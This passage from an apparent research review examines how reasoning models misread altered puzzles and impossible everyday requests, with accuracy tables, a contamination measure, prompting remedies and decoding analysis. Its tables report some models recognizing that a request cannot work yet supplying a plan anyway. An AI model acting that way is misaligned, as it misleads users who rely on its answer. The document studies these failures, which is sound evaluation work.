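| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30.23 → 38.36 | 40.90 → 39.12 | 45.77 → 42.46 | 59.12 → 49.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.66 → 37.19 | 74.30 → 38.28 | 43.38 → 29.60 | 45.14 → 33.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.53 → 37.97 | 74.16 → 38.49 | 42.65 → 20.77 | 46.17 → 24.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.98 → 50.55 | 66.21 → 51.73 | 45.59 → 39.71 | 54.72 → 49.09 |
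| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.94 → 65.63 | 70.09 → 69.44 | 52.21 → 46.12 | 58.64 → 50.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.28 → 52.81 | 79.97 → 65.88 | 50.74 → 46.72 | 57.80 → 57.00 |

Switching on reasoning cut the Qwen3 models' accuracy on the altered puzzles by 27 to 30 points and Claude's by 20 points. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, so reasoning does not always lower accuracy.

The score when understood can make reasoning look worse than it is. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B reflected the condition in 98% of its attempts and Qwen2.5-32B in 73%. QwQ therefore solved more puzzles overall, but its score when understood was slightly lower, perhaps because it also understood harder puzzles that Qwen2.5 misread. On AIME, the drop from 59.12 to 49.21 shrinks to about 3 points when all attempts are counted, which is well within the margin of error.

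The same issue affects the claim that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, makes models more rigid. Jang and colleagues base this claim mostly on the score when understood. Two other reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-32B solved more of the altered AIME problems than Qwen2.5-32B itself (52.21% and 48.90%, against 45.77%). Most of the reasoning models based on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions solved fewer.

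The mathematics scores have another weakness. Jang and colleagues print six of the altered problems with their solutions, and three of these are faulty:

- One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key accepts x = −1, which makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi, where the letters are the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.
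- A third asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1, so no least value exists.

A model that worked carefully through the first two would have its correct answers marked wrong. If many of the other answer keys have similar errors, the mathematics scoring could penalize good reasoning, so the puzzle results are better evidence.

### How familiar reasoning takes over

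Jang and colleagues also measured how much of each chain of thought resembled the solution to the original problem. They used a model that turns text into vectors to compare every paragraph with the original solution and the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

A 10-paragraph chain with four such paragraphs has a ratio of 40%. Jang and colleagues found little effect on accuracy up to about that ratio, but accuracy fell sharply above it. When reasoning models gave wrong answers, the contamination tended to grow as the chain went on. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend.

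This fits the idea that a model drifts into a memorized solution and then builds on it. But the ratio does not prove that the drift causes the error, since any model solving the wrong problem will write paragraphs that resemble the wrong solution. The measure is also crude, because it could count a paragraph as contaminated when the paragraph describes the familiar solution only to reject it. This may be one reason why moderate levels of contamination do no harm.

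Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the contaminated reasoning. In "interpretation overload", the model reads a plain condition in several ways and may switch between them partway through. In "input distrust", it assumes the user made a typo or translation error, as in the Tower of Hanoi example. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

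Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities for the first two. A model that answers immediately has no intermediate steps in which to reason its way to rejecting a clear condition, as the reasoning model did with the infertile rabbits.

### Hints and shorter reasoning

Jang and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B. First, they wrote three hints based on the three patterns and added them, one at a time, to the model's response. The hints stated that the problem contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions. Second, they stopped the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer immediately. The table gives accuracy over all attempts, in percent.

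| Change | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.60 | 72.79 | 30.63 | 85.50 |
| Hint 1 | 42.65 | 75.74 | 40.50 | 85.50 |
| Hint 2 | 37.50 | 73.53 | 37.00 | 85.00 |
| Hint 3 | 36.03 | 69.85 | 32.00 | 87.00 |
| Stop after 2,000 tokens | 51.47 | 28.68 | 42.00 | 68.00 |
| Stop after 6,000 tokens | 39.71 | 50.00 | 34.00 | 81.00 |

The first hint closed 30% of the gap between scores on the original and altered problems on AIME and 18% on MATH500, without lowering scores on the originals. This is better than most models did with the Forced Correct notice. However, the result comes from a single model, and the margin of error on the altered AIME problems is about 8 points. The answer keys may also contain errors here, too.

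Even the best hint only brought the model's scores back to about the level it reached with reasoning switched off, when it scored 43.38% on altered AIME and 47.13% on altered MATH500. For altered questions alone, switching off reasoning would have worked as well as the hint or better.

A developer couldn't stop the reasoning early for every question, because the 2,000-token limit raised the score on altered AIME questions by 22 points but lowered the score on the original questions by 44. By the break-even formula, about two thirds of all questions would have to be altered before the limit raised the overall score.

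More reasoning can also improve accuracy on altered problems. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 19.12% to 22.79% on altered AIME and from 26.50% to 38.50% on altered MATH500. A model may need some reasoning to solve the altered problem, even if further reasoning gives it more chances to return to the original.

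### Context-aware decoding during a long chain of thought

Context-aware decoding (CAD) should become less effective once a reasoning model has copied the decisive condition into its chain of thought, because the condition is then in the input to both of CAD's runs.

In the worked proverb, the instruction cut the lead of "never" from 6 to 1, so CAD needed a contrast strength of only 0.2. If the model first writes, "The user wants the quote to end in 'early'," the lead in the run without the instruction might fall from 6 to 1.2. With "never" still leading by 1 in the full run, the instruction would then cut the lead by only 0.2, and CAD would need a contrast strength of 1/0.2, or 5, which is 25 times as high. What Jiang and colleagues call the reversal threshold would rise from 1.2 to 6.

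This is an inference from the rule, since no published test seems to have measured how CAD's effect changes over a long chain of thought. CAD could still help at the start, before the model has written down the condition, and that might be enough if it made the model begin with the right problem.

The risk of damage does not shrink in the same way, because CAD changes the probabilities of every token. Suppose it replaced one token in a thousand with a harmful one. The chance of at least one such error would be about 1% in a ten-token answer and 98% in a 4,000-token chain of reasoning, though the model might correct some errors later in the chain.

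One way around the shared text is to treat the chain of thought itself as the context. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) calls this Rationale Contrastive Decoding. After the model writes its reasoning, the method compares a run given the question and the reasoning with a run given only the question. It then uses CAD's formula to favor answers that the reasoning made more likely. The method is meant for cases where a model reasons well but then gives the answer it would have given without the reasoning.

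On altered puzzles, whether this contrast helps would depend on whether the reasoning was right. The puzzle in which all the ants walk clockwise can illustrate this, using invented logits and a contrast strength of 1. From the question alone, "three quarters" has a logit of 5 and "zero" has 1. If sound reasoning changes these to 3 and 2.5, the rule gives scores of 1 and 4, so the correct answer, "zero", ranks first. But if the model reproduces the standard solution, the logits might become 7 and 1. The scores are then 9 and 1, which makes the wrong answer even more likely. The contamination results suggest that models would often reproduce the standard solution.

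### Where the models of 2026 stand

Some of the older gaps have closed for at least one model. In 2025, o3 scored slightly higher on the altered puzzles than on the originals for the 64 Unpuzzles items with versions in new settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models in *The Riddle Riddle*, averaging 91% across original and altered riddles. Even if it solved every original, it must have solved about 82% of the altered ones, slightly more than the human participants did.

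The other eight models did much worse. Each of them looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles, where a literal answer was enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops between original and altered riddles. The prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left no room for visible working beforehand. *The Riddle Riddle* reports that no model used extended reasoning. However, it mostly kept the default settings, and Google's Pro models usually reason by default, so Gemini's lead might partly reflect hidden reasoning. (Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops all the same.)

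Results on the car wash question also depend on whether a model can write anything before it chooses. Li and colleagues added "Final:" after the prompt and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at that point, so the six models that preferred walking had no chance to reason first. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials with the STAR framework, which puts the situation and the task before the answer. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17 of 20 trials in Jo's similar test. All three main conditions in the newer study used STAR, so the result doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6 still needed it.

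A larger test of the same kind of mistake suggests that models still make it. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 everyday requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include prices, times or distances that could lead a model to start calculating. A correct reply points out the problem instead of supplying a plan. As with the altered puzzles, the model has to notice a condition that makes the usual kind of answer wrong. The table shows results for five of the twelve models, as percentages of requests.

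| Model | Pointed out the problem and declined | Recognized it but complied | Complied without raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is newer than DeepSeek-R1 and missed the problem less often, but it scored lower because it more often recognized the problem and helped anyway. GLM-5.1 complied in most cases where it recognized the problem. More reasoning may help a model find the problem, but it won't fix a tendency to comply anyway.

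These scores don't show how often the models fail in daily use. Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until a strong reasoning model failed on them, then kept the ones that produced the worst failures. The models also usually had the relevant information. Wu and colleagues took replies in which four models had recognized a problem but complied anyway, and told the models outright what was wrong. The models then replied correctly more than 90% of the time.

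Three simple prompts still raised scores considerably when Wu and colleagues tested them on the whole set with two models. One was an instruction to check first whether the task was feasible, one required an explicit verdict before the model continued, and one included a warning that the request might rest on an impossible premise. The open-ended check worked best and the required verdict worst, perhaps because the model sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it. However, every request in the set was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored well, and the results don't show whether these prompts would worsen responses to ordinary requests.

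Scores for the newest models on RoR-Bench, Unpuzzles and ReasoningTrap are hard to find, as are tests of decoding methods on any recent reasoning model. Rereading seems the easiest prompting method for reasoning to replace, since most of its benefit on text disappeared when models could reason first. Warnings and feasibility checks seem more likely to remain useful, since asking for the type of defect still helped a recent model, Claude Opus 5, reject impossible engineering problems.
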